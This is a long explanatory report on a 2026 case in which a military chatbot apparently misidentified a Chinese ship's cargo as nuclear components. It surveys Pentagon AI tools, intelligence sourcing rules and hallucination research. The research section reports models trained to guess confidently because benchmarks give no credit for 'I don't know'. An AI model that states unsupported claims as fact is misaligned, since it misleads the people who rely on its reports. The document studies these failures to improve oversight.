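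Such a mechanism would probably not have prevented the cargo report. The commanders preparing the boarding did not know that their intelligence was false, so they had no technical failure to tell China about. They could have asked Beijing what the ship was carrying, but if the report had been true, asking would have warned China and perhaps exposed the intercepts. A crisis channel would have been more useful after a boarding. If a team had searched the ship and found no nuclear components, Washington could have explained the mistake before a Chinese commander decided how to respond. This is a reasonable argument for having a channel, though it would do little to help the crew and the boarding team during the search.

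The other analyst, Tian Feng, formerly headed a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian said that large AI models remain prone to hallucination, and that intelligence services should keep checking information against several sources, as they traditionally have. The advice is sound, but the chatbot had already combined several sources, so it would have worked only if somebody had checked each one separately for any mention of nuclear components.

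Feng's article is mild for a story about armed Americans preparing to board a Chinese ship. It does not demand an apology or an explanation, and it presents the episode as a reason for the two countries to work together. The Global Times is often harsher about the US military, so the restraint may reflect that the government preferred to cooperate on AI at the time. It could equally reflect the choice of two commentators from academia and industry on a Sunday. Either way, the article is weak evidence of Beijing's position.

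## Which chatbots military analysts could use, and under what rules

CNN could not identify the chatbot but reported that it drew on classified signals intelligence, which the military allows only on certain computer networks. The likely candidates are therefore the AI tools running on those networks in spring 2026. The Pentagon was adding tools quickly at the time, so the list changes if the episode happened a month or two earlier or later.

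### Classification and impact levels

The US government's three main levels for sensitive information are, from lowest to highest, confidential, secret and top secret, according to the German broadcaster DW. Much signals intelligence is top secret, but agencies release some of it at the secret level so that more people can read it.

The Pentagon rates the cloud systems that hold its data on a separate scale of "impact levels". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) describes the three relevant levels. Impact Level 5 (IL5) is the highest level for controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but is still restricted by the government. IL6 systems can process classified data, and IL7 covers top secret and other highly sensitive material. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) specifies that IL6 is for secret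 data and calls IL7 a "semi-official term".

These levels concern how well a system protects data, not whether a chatbot's answers are correct. The same language model will make much the same mistakes on a top-secret network as on a home laptop. Officials could approve a chatbot for handling intercepts without testing whether it can tell a centrifuge part from a pump part.

### The tools available by spring 2026

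The most widely available tool was GenAI.mil, a platform that the Pentagon opened to all service members and civilian staff in December 2025, starting with Google's Gemini. More than 1.3 million people used it in five months, according to *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a 1 May announcement from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). An analyst in Hawaii would almost certainly have had access. But GenAI.mil operated at IL5, a security level for unclassified data, so nobody should have put secret intercepts into it. In January Hegseth had promised to bring leading models to staff "at all classification levels", but DefenseScoop still described the platform as an IL5 service in May.

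Parts of the military and the intelligence agencies had also built their own chatbots. The Air Force started an experimental one called NIPRGPT on its unclassified network in 2024. The CIA developed Osiris, which analysts across the intelligence agencies used to search and summarize publicly available material. Neither was meant for intercepts. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft had offered OpenAI's GPT-4 for top-secret networks in May 2024, though the government still had to accredit it. Agencies don't always announce their internal tools, so SOCPAC or a partner agency could have had a classified chatbot that no public document mentions.

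The best-documented model on classified networks was Anthropic's Claude, which the military used through Maven, a set of tools from the data company Palantir. Fortune (2026) wrote on 7 March that Claude had "until recently" been the only AI model authorized for classified settings. By then Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Trump had ordered the government to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon got six months to phase them out, which would have run until about the end of August. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two sources who said the military had used Claude in the attack on Iran and was still using it. The ban therefore does not rule out Claude as the chatbot in this case, but Claude's use elsewhere in the war does not show that an analyst at SOCPAC had access to it.

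Anthropic's competitors were making agreements with the Pentagon as Anthropic was leaving. Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, cites a report of 23 February that the Pentagon had agreed to use xAI's Grok in classified systems, and OpenAI's announcement of its own agreement five days later. These agreements don't show that analysts had access to the tools, but there is some evidence that the companies' tools were in use before May. *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that the department had already deployed OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, for military scenarios. It is unclear on which networks.

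On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on IL6 and IL7 networks. Not all eight are candidates for having supplied the analyst's chatbot. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies, and Reflection had yet to release a model publicly when Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth in July. Breaking Defense reported that some of the companies were still settling contract details when the agreements were announced, and that officials gave no date for when the models would be available. The agreements have little to do with the cargo report if the analyst wrote it in March or April, though some of the new models might have been running by late May or June.

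| Tool | Date | Level | Suitable for secret intercepts in spring 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbots on the internet | Throughout | None | No |
| GenAI.mil | December 2025 | IL5 | No |
| Claude, through Palantir's Maven | In use before 2026; phase-out ordered around the start of March | Classified | Yes, up to the level of the network |
| Grok | Deal reported 23 February | Classified | Only once deployed; date not public |
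| OpenAI's models | Agreement announced 28 February | Classified | Only once deployed; date not public |
| Models from the eight companies | Agreements announced 1 May | IL6 and IL7 | Only once deployed; dates not public |
| Agencies' own classified chatbots | Not public | Not public | Possibly |

### What the signals intelligence implies

If the chatbot combined open-source and signals intelligence, as CNN reported, either it ran on a network approved for signals intelligence or someone gave it material it should not have received.

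If the chatbot was on an approved network, the analyst may have broken no security rule and may have been using the tool much as the Pentagon intended. The failure would then be the chatbot's answer and the lack of checking. The same failure could happen at any headquarters with the same tool, and tighter security would not prevent it.

If the analyst instead used GenAI.mil or a public website, there was a security breach as well as a false report. The breach would be more serious with a public chatbot, because it would have put secret intercepts on a company's ordinary servers, whereas GenAI.mil is a military system. In either case the analyst would have ignored a clear and long-standing rule, and the episode would be weaker evidence about the Pentagon's newer AI policies. An intermediate possibility is that the analyst put top-secret intercepts into a chatbot approved only for secret material.

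An approved classified tool seems somewhat more likely, though the public evidence is not conclusive. The military keeps its classified networks separate from the internet, so to move an intercept online an analyst would have to retype it or carry it across on a disk, which is slow and forbidden. None of the published summaries mentions a security breach, and CNN's sources would have had good reason to bring one up if they knew of it. But people break these rules for convenience, and Hegseth discussed strikes in Yemen on a commercial messaging app.

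The inference also depends on the chatbot itself having received the intercepts, a detail that CNN's sources may have described loosely. If the chatbot received only public information and the analyst added the intercepts to its answer afterward, the intercepts don't indicate which network the chatbot was on, and the analyst could have used any tool in the table.

A chatbot can be both "commercial" and "government." Claude inside Maven was a commercial model on a government network, as is any model on GenAI.mil. Knowing the network's classification level and whether the chatbot could search intelligence files would be more informative than knowing which label was used.

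In March, Senator Mark Warner and five colleagues asked xAI, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft which models they had given the Pentagon, in which computing environments and at which classification levels. *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies’ Engagements* (2026), from Warner's office, reproduces the letter, which set a deadline of 3 April. It is unclear whether any company answered. Complete answers would have shortened the list of candidate chatbots considerably, although the senators did not write to Anthropic.

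### The rules before the war

The Defense Department adopted five principles for AI in 2020 and, as Schuler notes, has kept them: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means staff must use appropriate judgment and remain answerable for how they use AI, so the analyst could not simply blame the chatbot for the cargo report. "Traceable" means staff should understand the technology and be able to audit its methods and data. "Governable" means people can detect unintended behavior and switch a system off.

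The "reliable" principle is the hardest to apply to a chatbot. It calls for the department to define a system's uses and test it for them, which works well for software that finds tanks in satellite photographs, but people can ask a chatbot about anything. A test of how well it summarizes documents would show little about whether it can identify nuclear components from a manifest. The principles also don't set out how a user should check a particular answer.

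President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, added government-wide rules for AI in national security systems. Its stated aim was to harness the technology while protecting human rights, privacy and safety. A framework published with it barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned readers of this.

Whether the cargo report fell under that ban depends on the word "solely". The analyst supplied the intelligence about the manifest and may have edited the text, so a lawyer could argue that the report was partly human work. That argument would be weak if the analyst only passed along the chatbot's conclusion. If the ban did apply and the report carried no warning, whoever released it broke an existing rule.

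The memorandum was very probably still in force at the time. Trump revoked it on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also rescinded its associated guidance. Unless the episode happened in the last two weeks of spring, it came before the revocation, so the revocation cannot have caused it. Warner and two other senators cited the revocation alongside the ship in September, and the timing weakens that part of their case. It does not affect their broader complaint, because the administration had changed its approach to AI months earlier.

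### The January strategy

Hegseth signed the AI Acceleration Strategy on 9 January, about seven weeks before the war. The memo, published by the Department of War (2026) as *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force and set up seven projects, including GenAI.mil. Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means roughly how closely a model's behavior matches what people want.

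Several of the orders could have affected an analyst at SOCPAC:

- Every combatant command had 30 days to appoint an AI Integration Lead and name at least three AI projects to push forward. Both of SOCPAC's parents, SOCOM and INDOPACOM, are combatant commands.
- The Pentagon's AI office was to measure how much people used AI systems and what effect the systems had on missions, and these measures would largely decide future funding.
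- The latest models were to reach the military within 30 days of their public release.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" could waive any requirement that was not in a statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" to eliminate included test and evaluation.

In a speech that month, Hegseth said that such barriers were "now treated as operational risks", according to Air University, the Air Force's education center. He may have meant slow paperwork more than the tests themselves, and there is no public evidence that the board waived a test of the chatbot in this case. The 30-day target could help analysts, because newer models tend to make fewer mistakes, but it could also hurt, because a month is a short time to find out where a new model fails at intelligence work.

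The memo's "Responsible AI" section differs from the 2020 principles. Hegseth used it to reject models with "ideological 'tuning'" and to require contracts that allow "any lawful use". He also ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo. The older principles remained in place, but an analyst reading both documents in spring 2026 could reasonably have concluded that using AI more was the urgent instruction. The memo's unclassified text has no procedure for checking chatbot output before it goes into a report.

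The documents show that the commands above SOCPAC were under orders to use more AI, but they don't establish that this policy caused the error. Only testimony from the analyst or a supervisor could show that anybody at SOCPAC felt pressured by those orders or skipped a check because of them.

### The case for speed and the case against

The Pentagon's reasons for moving fast include large time savings as well as competition with China. It said on 1 May that GenAI.mil was cutting many tasks "from months to days", but gave no examples. Michael's further reason for signing up so many suppliers at once was that the dispute with Anthropic had shown it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

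Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, told DefenseScoop that the expansion was "long overdue". Kahn gave modest examples, such as filling out rigid forms and formatting talking points correctly. The SOCPAC analyst's second use of AI was also of this kind, which is safe only if the text being formatted is true.

The unauthorized use of public chatbots gives the Pentagon another argument for adopting chatbots quickly, and perhaps a better one than the race with China. Analysts who know from home what a good chatbot can do will be tempted to use one at work, even if the Pentagon slows down. If they have one on the classified network, they have less reason to copy intercepts elsewhere.

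Critics mostly accept that the military should use AI, but object to how little it has disclosed about safeguards. Warner and the other senators who wrote in March called rapid adoption "a legitimate objective", but said the January strategy was "conspicuously silent" on governance. Warren complained in July that the Pentagon had given Congress no meaningful detail on testing, and that the only evidence of success in its announcement was the amount of use. The number of users and prompts on GenAI.mil doesn't measure whether the answers were right. Warren asked Hegseth to explain by 20 July how the department validates AI-generated targeting information and compares the accuracy of different models. It is unclear whether he replied.

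Defense One (2026) quoted a warning that chatbots can discourage experienced analysts from following the hunches that help them spot rare exceptions. Kahn supports the expansion but said the Pentagon's next step must be to train users against automation bias.

Trump's June directive partly addresses these concerns. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described it as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. The privacy group EPIC was harsher, writing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. But Trump also ordered a new governance policy within 90 days, by 3 September, and a training curriculum and standard testing methods within 120 days, by 3 October. The old guidance lapsed at once, so the government could go up to three months without replacing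 it.

CNN's article appeared between the two deadlines. According to Schuler's summary, it reported that the military and intelligence agencies were still adopting AI in a decentralized way, with different systems and safety procedures and no single standard for verifying AI output. Some variety is sensible because a logistics office and an intelligence staff face different risks, but it becomes a problem when a report leaves the headquarters that wrote it. A CENTCOM officer who received the cargo report could not have assumed that SOCPAC checked AI output the way CENTCOM did. Without a label, the officer would not have known that the report included AI output.

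## What US standards require of an intelligence report

US intelligence agencies have no single way of checking AI output, but they share written standards for the reports their analysts send out. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, issues these standards as numbered directives. Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), covers how analysts should reason and state their conclusions. Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers how they should cite their evidence.

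### Whom the rules bind

Both directives date from January 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*. They were still in force in spring 2026, when ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* listed both. ODNI has made only minor amendments to Directive 203 since 2015. One requires agency heads to make sure analysts are trained in the standards every year.

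It is less clear whether the directives bound SOCPAC. They apply to the "intelligence community", which a 1947 law defines mainly by listing its members. The list includes the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the intelligence branches of the armed services, but not the regional commands or their special operations headquarters. The president can add to the list, as can the director of national intelligence and the defense secretary jointly, but there is no public sign that anyone has added SOCPAC. The standards could still have covered the analyst who wrote the cargo report, because many civilian analysts at military commands are DIA employees and the Pentagon can order its commands to follow the standards.

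SOCPAC must follow joint doctrine, the military's written guidance for headquarters that combine several services, unless a commander judges that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. The main publication on intelligence, Joint Publication 2-0, describes a process in which staff plan, collect, process, analyze and distribute intelligence, evaluating it as they go. According to the public 2013 edition, a commander's decision may depend on knowing whether intelligence is fact or assumption, what logic produced it and how confident the intelligence staff are. A commander preparing to board a Chinese ship therefore had good reason to ask SOCPAC about all three. The military has revised the publication since 2013, and it is unclear how the current edition treats AI.

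### What a report has to contain

Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the sources and methods behind a judgment and how good they are. Relevant factors include a source's age, its completeness, and the possibility that somebody is using it to deceive.

Analysts must also express uncertainty in fixed terms. ODNI's scale has seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). "Likely" means 55–80%, and "very unlikely" means 5–20%. Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how well supported a judgment is, so an analyst can have high confidence that something is unlikely. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

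The report must distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgments. If an argument depends on an assumption, the analyst should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. The analyst should also assess other plausible explanations. ODNI calls this "particularly important" in several situations, including when an unlikely event could have large effects. Nuclear cargo on a Chinese ship during a war would fit that description.

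Some parts of the directive encourage analysts to report quickly and plainly. Analysis must reach readers in time for them to act on it and put its main message at the top, and analysts should not avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. So an analyst who suspected a nuclear shipment had a duty to tell someone, and waiting a week to perfect the report could also have been a failure.

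Directive 206 adds that analysts must write an endnote whenever a specific part of the analysis depends on a source, and that they should cite the most original source available. If the source's relevance wouldn't be obvious to a reader who opens it, the report has to explain it. Under these rules, the cargo report could not have cited the chatbot's summary in place of the manifest.

Directive 206 formally applies only to the types of report that each agency has registered as "covered". But ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (Directive 208, 2017) tells agencies to use proper sourcing in all analytic products, so an agency could not easily defend an unsourced report by saying its format was never registered.

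### Guidance on AI in intelligence products

In December 2024, ODNI supplemented Directive 206 with Standard 206-01, which covers how to cite public and commercial information. Federal News Network reported that the standard also covers how to cite generative AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Bob Wilkinson, a retired Army intelligence officer who trains analysts, told the outlet that it applies to all-source analysis, which combines several kinds of intelligence. The cargo report seems to have been all-source analysis.

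Pangea Research, which publishes guides to intelligence sourcing, explains that the standard treats an AI tool as a source whose reliability readers need to judge. The same model can give different answers depending on its version, its settings and the wording of the question, so an analyst who relied on a chatbot should record these details. The standard may not cover a chatbot's analysis of a secret intercept, because it mainly concerns information from unclassified sources.

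ODNI's Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains the most relevant rule. Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. This threshold is lower than the "solely" in President Biden's 2024 framework. The cargo report would have met the lower threshold on almost any version of CNN's account, because the analyst used AI for both the identification and the write-up.

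But agencies may leave out the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect their sources and methods. That exception could cover much wartime reporting. If officials had to discover the chatbot's role themselves, as CNN's account suggests, the analyst may have broken the rule, SOCPAC may have relied on the exception, or the rule may not have applied to SOCPAC.

Under Directive 505, staff also remain responsible for analysis they derive from AI and must be able to challenge and reject its findings. Agencies must design their AI tools, "when relevant", so that analysts can follow Directives 203 and 206. They must also preserve the link between a tool's input data and its output, but only "to the maximum extent practicable". A chatbot that cites a passage for each claim would meet this last requirement fairly well, but one that gives only a conclusion could still pass if its makers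 persuaded an agency that nothing better was practical.

Free public chatbots are mostly exempt from the directive if staff use them lawfully. The exemption would no longer apply if an analyst typed secret intercepts into one. The directive would cover a chatbot supplied by the Pentagon if an intelligence agency used it for intelligence work.

Directive 505 was probably in force at the time of the cargo report. After Trump took office, ODNI kept the directive but amended it to reflect new executive orders on other subjects. The directive is based partly on Biden's memorandum, which Trump revoked on 5 June, so it is less certain that the directive remained in force after that date.

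No equivalent rule is known for military commands outside the intelligence community. The Pentagon's office for responsible AI might have written one, but it had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

### The cargo claim under these rules

Consider the claim "the ship is carrying components of a nuclear weapons program". The real manifest and intercepts are secret, so suppose that the manifest listed industrial valves and that an intercepted call mentioned valves too. A report that followed the directives might then read:

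> The manifest lists 40 crates of industrial valves for a trading company. The shipper wrote this description, and nobody has inspected the crates. In an intercepted call, an employee of the trading company asked when "the valves" would arrive but did not name the ship or the final buyer. An AI chatbot given both documents identified the valves as parts for a nuclear weapons program. Neither document mentions such a program. The valves are very unlikely to be for nuclear use, because refineries and desalination plants buy far more of them than nuclear programs do. Our confidence in this judgment is low because we do not know the buyer or the valves' specifications.

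Endnotes would cite the manifest, the intercept and the exchange with the chatbot. A commander who read such a report would probably ask for more intelligence before sending anyone to board the ship.

"Very unlikely" is a reasonable estimate because most valves have ordinary uses, so an analyst needs strong evidence to conclude that a shipment of them contains nuclear components. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one in 100 shipments of such valves goes to a nuclear weapons program, and that a call like this one is ten times as likely if the shipment is nuclear as if it is not. The call then raises the odds from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%. To call the nuclear explanation "likely", the analyst would need evidence about 120 times as probable with a nuclear cargo as with an ordinary one. A flat statement that the ship "is carrying" nuclear components suggests near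 certainty, and a probability of 95% would require a ratio of almost 1,900. A known nuclear buyer would change these numbers a great deal.

The place where the error should have become visible depends on what kind of error it was:

- If the chatbot invented the nuclear connection, the analyst should have noticed while writing the endnotes, because there was no passage to cite.
- If the chatbot misread a real dual-use item, the analyst could have cited the manifest entry, but it would have said "valves". Directive 206 would then require an explanation of why valves pointed to a weapons program, and the analyst would have had to supply the missing argument or notice that there wasn't one.
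- If the chatbot joined an intercept about one shipment to the manifest of another, both citations would look sound. The mistake would show only when someone compared the names, dates and ports in the two documents.

The requirement to consider alternatives gives analysts another chance to catch a misread dual-use item. An analyst who has to write down what else the valves could be for will usually think of a refinery. The requirement would help less if the chatbot had also invented technical details, such as an alloy used only in enrichment plants, because these would seem to rule out a refinery.

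Earlier reporting could also have raised doubts. Directive 203 requires analysts to explain how a major judgment fits with previous analysis or to note that it is the first on its subject. If another command had already treated the ship as an ordinary trading vessel, SOCPAC's analysts should have said so in the cargo report, and readers would have known to ask why SOCPAC disagreed.

ODNI requires citations partly so that readers can find and retrieve the sources. It is unclear whether the cargo report had endnotes. If it did, any reader with the right clearance could have followed them to the manifest after release. It is also unclear whether anyone opened the sources before the late check that stopped the boarding. Even a reader without clearance for the intercept could have noticed that the report described no evidence of nuclear use.

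### Quick reports and reviewed assessments

CNN's description of a standard intelligence report could fit either a quick report from the field or a full assessment. A field report passes on new information within hours, sometimes with a sentence or two of comment. A full assessment takes longer because its author weighs everything available on the subject, and supervisors and often other offices read the draft.

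ODNI lets analysts apply Directive 203 in a way that suits a report's purpose and deadline, so a field report doesn't need a page on alternative explanations. For urgent work, including "time-sensitive or unit-level military operations", Directive 206 lets an agency send out a report without full sourcing and reissue it with the citations within 30 days.

If the cargo report was an urgent product, SOCPAC could have used the exception in Directive 206 to supply the manifest citation weeks after armed personnel had boarded the ship. The endnotes, which were the best chance of catching an invented claim, would have come too late. ODNI's reason for the exception is sound, because troops sometimes need a warning before anyone has time to format its sources. But late citations can do harm when a warning leads to the boarding of a Chinese ship.

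The exception covers citations and does not excuse a false or overconfident claim. Even a hurried analyst could have written "manifest lists valves; chatbot suggests nuclear use; not checked" in less than a minute, and the reader would have known nearly everything that mattered.

Neither directive requires a second person to compare a draft's main claim with the cited sources before release. Directive 203 makes agency heads responsible for seeing that their reports meet the standards, and it requires programs for evaluating reports. ODNI also evaluates hundreds of finished products from across the agencies. These programs help with training, but they look at reports that readers already have. Agencies usually have their own procedures for supervisors to approve reports, and SOCPAC probably has one too, though none is public.

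Directive 206 defines a "disseminated analytic product" as one that the agency has "reviewed or validated" and sent to readers outside it. Read literally, this exempts a report that nobody reviewed from the sourcing rules, even though those rules matter most for such a report. ODNI surely didn't intend this, and Directive 208's broader wording would cover much of the gap.

What went wrong also depends on which kind of report it was. If the cargo report was a full assessment, at least one reviewer probably read the nuclear claim and let it pass, and SOCPAC would need to examine what its reviewers check. If it was a field report, SOCPAC may have followed its normal procedure, and the more serious mistake would be other headquarters planning a boarding based on an unreviewed report. Joint doctrine gives commanders reason to ask about the basis of such a report, so those headquarters would share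 responsibility with SOCPAC.

### Whether the existing rules were enough

A defender of the current rules could argue that the analyst only had to follow them. Checking a claim about one cargo against a small file of documents is ordinary work and requires no knowledge of how language models reach their answers. An analyst who got the same claim from a colleague would also have had to find the supporting passage before reporting it.

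The opposing view is that the rules assume a writer who knows why the report reaches its conclusion. Directive 203 requires analysts to describe their methods, but an analyst can't describe how a chatbot weighed an intercept against a manifest. The chatbot's own explanation may be plausible but have little to do with how it produced the original answer. If the analyst has AI write the report, it can also supply a paragraph on source quality, a confidence level and two alternative explanations. The report could then appear to meet the standards even though nobody has done the thinking they are meant to ensure.

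The second use of AI makes this weakness worse. According to ODNI, accuracy includes making sure that readers receive the message the analyst intended. An AI rewrite meets that standard only if the analyst reads every sentence closely and still agrees with it.

Still, people can't fully trace their own reasoning either. An experienced analyst may suspect a shipment without being able to explain why. Directive 203 deals with this by requiring evidence and coherent reasoning for the judgment, wherever the idea came from. Analysts can handle a chatbot's claim about a single cargo the same way, by treating it as a lead they have to support from the documents.

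Checking citations works less well when a chatbot has searched a large collection of files. An analyst can open the five documents it cites but can't easily tell which ones it passed over, and one of those may have shown that the valves were for a refinery. Directive 203 requires analysts to acknowledge significant contrary information, which they can't do if they never saw it. The chatbot in this case may have been connected to classified files, and if so, checking its citations might not have been enough.

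On the public evidence, the first view explains the cargo report better. Officials found the misidentification once they looked closely, which suggests the error was not well hidden. But the rules had more ordinary gaps that left room for it. They may not have applied to SOCPAC, they let urgent reports go out before their citations, and they did not require anyone to check the main claim against its sources before release. ODNI or the Pentagon could close all three gaps without working out how to trace a chatbot's reasoning.

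The report's endnotes would be the most useful evidence for settling the matter. If they cite a manifest that plainly lists something harmless, neither the analyst nor any reviewer checked it. If they cite real documents that seem to support the nuclear claim, the error was harder to catch and the second view becomes more plausible. A record of the exchange with the chatbot may also survive. Under Directive 206, an agency that cites a source it does not routinely store, such as a "chat session transcript", has to keep a copy for at least a year. ODNI wrote that in 2015, presumably with conversations between people in mind, but the wording also fits a chatbot. If the directive applied and the analyst cited the exchange, SOCPAC has to keep it until at least spring 2027. If the analyst didn't cite it, the directive wouldn't require SOCPAC to keep it.

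## Experiments on chatbot errors and on the people who rely on them

Until someone publishes the analyst's exchange with the chatbot, the best evidence on how the false identification arose is indirect. Researchers have measured what mistakes chatbots make with documents and how often people accept those mistakes. Their results can't establish what happened in this case, but they make some explanations more plausible than others.

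### Six ways to get the cargo wrong

Suppose again that the manifest listed industrial valves. Several different errors could have turned them into parts of a nuclear weapons program:

- The chatbot invented an item, such as a crate of centrifuge parts, that no document mentioned.
- It misclassified dual-use goods, treating a possible nuclear use of the valves as the actual one.
- It merged two ships or two firms with similar names, and so attached a weapons supplier's record to an ordinary trading company.
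- It misread an intercept, for example by reporting a caller's joke or speculation as fact.
- It followed a leading question. An analyst who asks "Which of these items are for the nuclear program?" invites an answer that names some.
- It repeated an error in its input, such as a mistranslated manifest that already said "centrifuge valves".

The public record does not show which of these occurred. More than one may have, since a leading question, for instance, makes a misclassification more likely. If the chatbot only repeated an error in its input, it did not hallucinate, and the person to ask about the error would be whoever wrote or translated the earlier document.

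### Why language models guess

A language model writes its answer in small pieces, each time choosing a likely continuation of the question, the documents and its own words so far. This procedure doesn't check whether a statement is true. A small error can also lead to larger ones. Once an answer has described a valve as suitable for enrichment, a sentence about a nuclear buyer becomes a more likely continuation than one about a refinery.

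*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why chatbots so often guess confidently. The four researchers, three of whom work at OpenAI, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation follows the two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into true and false. They imagine using the model's own probabilities to sort an equal mix of true statements and plausible false ones. They prove that the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting, minus correction terms that are small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. A model that missorts 10% of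 the statements will therefore write false ones at least about 20% of the time.

Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, and a model has little evidence for a date that appeared only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. What a small trading company ships, and to whom, is a similar fact, because the training text may mention the company once or not at all.

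In the second stage, developers train the model to give more useful and accurate answers, which ought to remove many of these guesses. Kalai and colleagues argue that some survive because of how developers grade models. They found that nine of ten popular benchmarks (standard tests) gave no credit for "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right about a cargo, a guess on such a test earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so training for high scores encourages guessing.

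The researchers propose stating a confidence target in the instructions and penalizing wrong answers accordingly. With a target of 90%, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine. A guess with a 30% chance of being right would then score −6 on average (0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 9), so the model would score better by saying that it does not know.

False answers can still be avoided. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer from a fixed database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Their theory is also better at explaining why a model makes up missing information than why it misreads a page it has been given. They attribute some misreadings to weak models. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step, counted them correctly.

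The later paper *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models, without supplying any documents, on 59 questions about passages that officials had published with a mistake and then corrected. Only one of the 295 answers stated that the model did not know. Another 167 gave neither the mistaken nor the corrected version, and 57 of the remaining 127 (45%) repeated the original mistake. All five models, for example, described a safety test for food packaging as optional, as the uncorrected EU regulation did, although the corrected text makes it mandatory.

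Those mistakes came from the models' training text. The chatbot would probably repeat an error in the analyst's own files even more easily, because its input would contain the false statement and perhaps nothing that contradicted it.

### Error rates with the documents supplied

According to CNN's sources, the chatbot had intelligence to work from, so tests in which researchers supply the documents are more relevant to this case. The largest is *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026). Roig, who works at the company Kamiwaza AI, filled a database with facts and generated documents from it, so that every question had a known answer. Some questions were about people or things that were not in the documents, so any specific answer to them was made up.

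Roig tested 35 models that anyone can download, partly by asking them about things that did not exist. With documents totaling very roughly 24,000 words, the best model invented answers to 1.19% of these questions, most of the other strong models to about 5–7%, and the median model to about 25%. With about six times as much text, no model stayed below 10%, and one rose from 7% to about 70%. Being good at finding real facts did little to prevent invented answers. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions about single documents, but invented answers to about half of the questions about things that did not exist.

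The effect of length matters more if SOCPAC's chatbot was searching a large collection of classified files than if the analyst pasted in a manifest and two intercepts. Roig did not test the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which the military was more likely to be using, so the percentages may be too high for this case.

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested chatbots on a task closer to an analyst's work. They gathered 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about US efforts to ban TikTok, then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM (a Google tool that attaches citations to its answers) about this material. Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM.

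Mostly the chatbots added interpretations that the documents did not support, or turned somebody's opinion into a fact. Few of the errors were invented names or numbers. A senator's opinion at a hearing, for example, became a plain statement about TikTok's dangers. The same change could be disastrous with an intercept. If a caller says "customs will think these are for centrifuges", a summary that leaves out the caller and the doubt turns the remark into a finding that the goods are for centrifuges. The percentages are less well established than the kinds of error, because one researcher judged all the answers and there were only 40.

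An analyst's sources can also disagree. The manifest might describe valves for a refinery while an intercept hints at something secret. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, gave GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B 100 questions, along with web pages that disagreed on the answers. They broke each answer into single claims and compared every claim with every page. Between 50% and 56% of the claims were supported by one page and contradicted by another, but were worded without acknowledging both. An answer that takes one side without saying so is a bad basis for a judgment about a ship, although the questions in this study were matters of opinion, such as whether a style of web design is good, and the models were fairly small.

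Two tests suggest that mistaken identity is a common chatbot error, though it gets less attention than invention. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) describes a benchmark of office and research tasks on which GPT-5.5 returned plausible but wrong identifiers. Asked to trace a chain of co-authors, it put the wrong people in the middle. Tracing a cargo from a shipper through a trading company to the final buyer is a similar task. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports a test in which three models filled in the standard details of scientific papers. The models got 80–89% of the individual details right, but only 46–54% of the records were entirely correct. Missing details were more common than invented ones.

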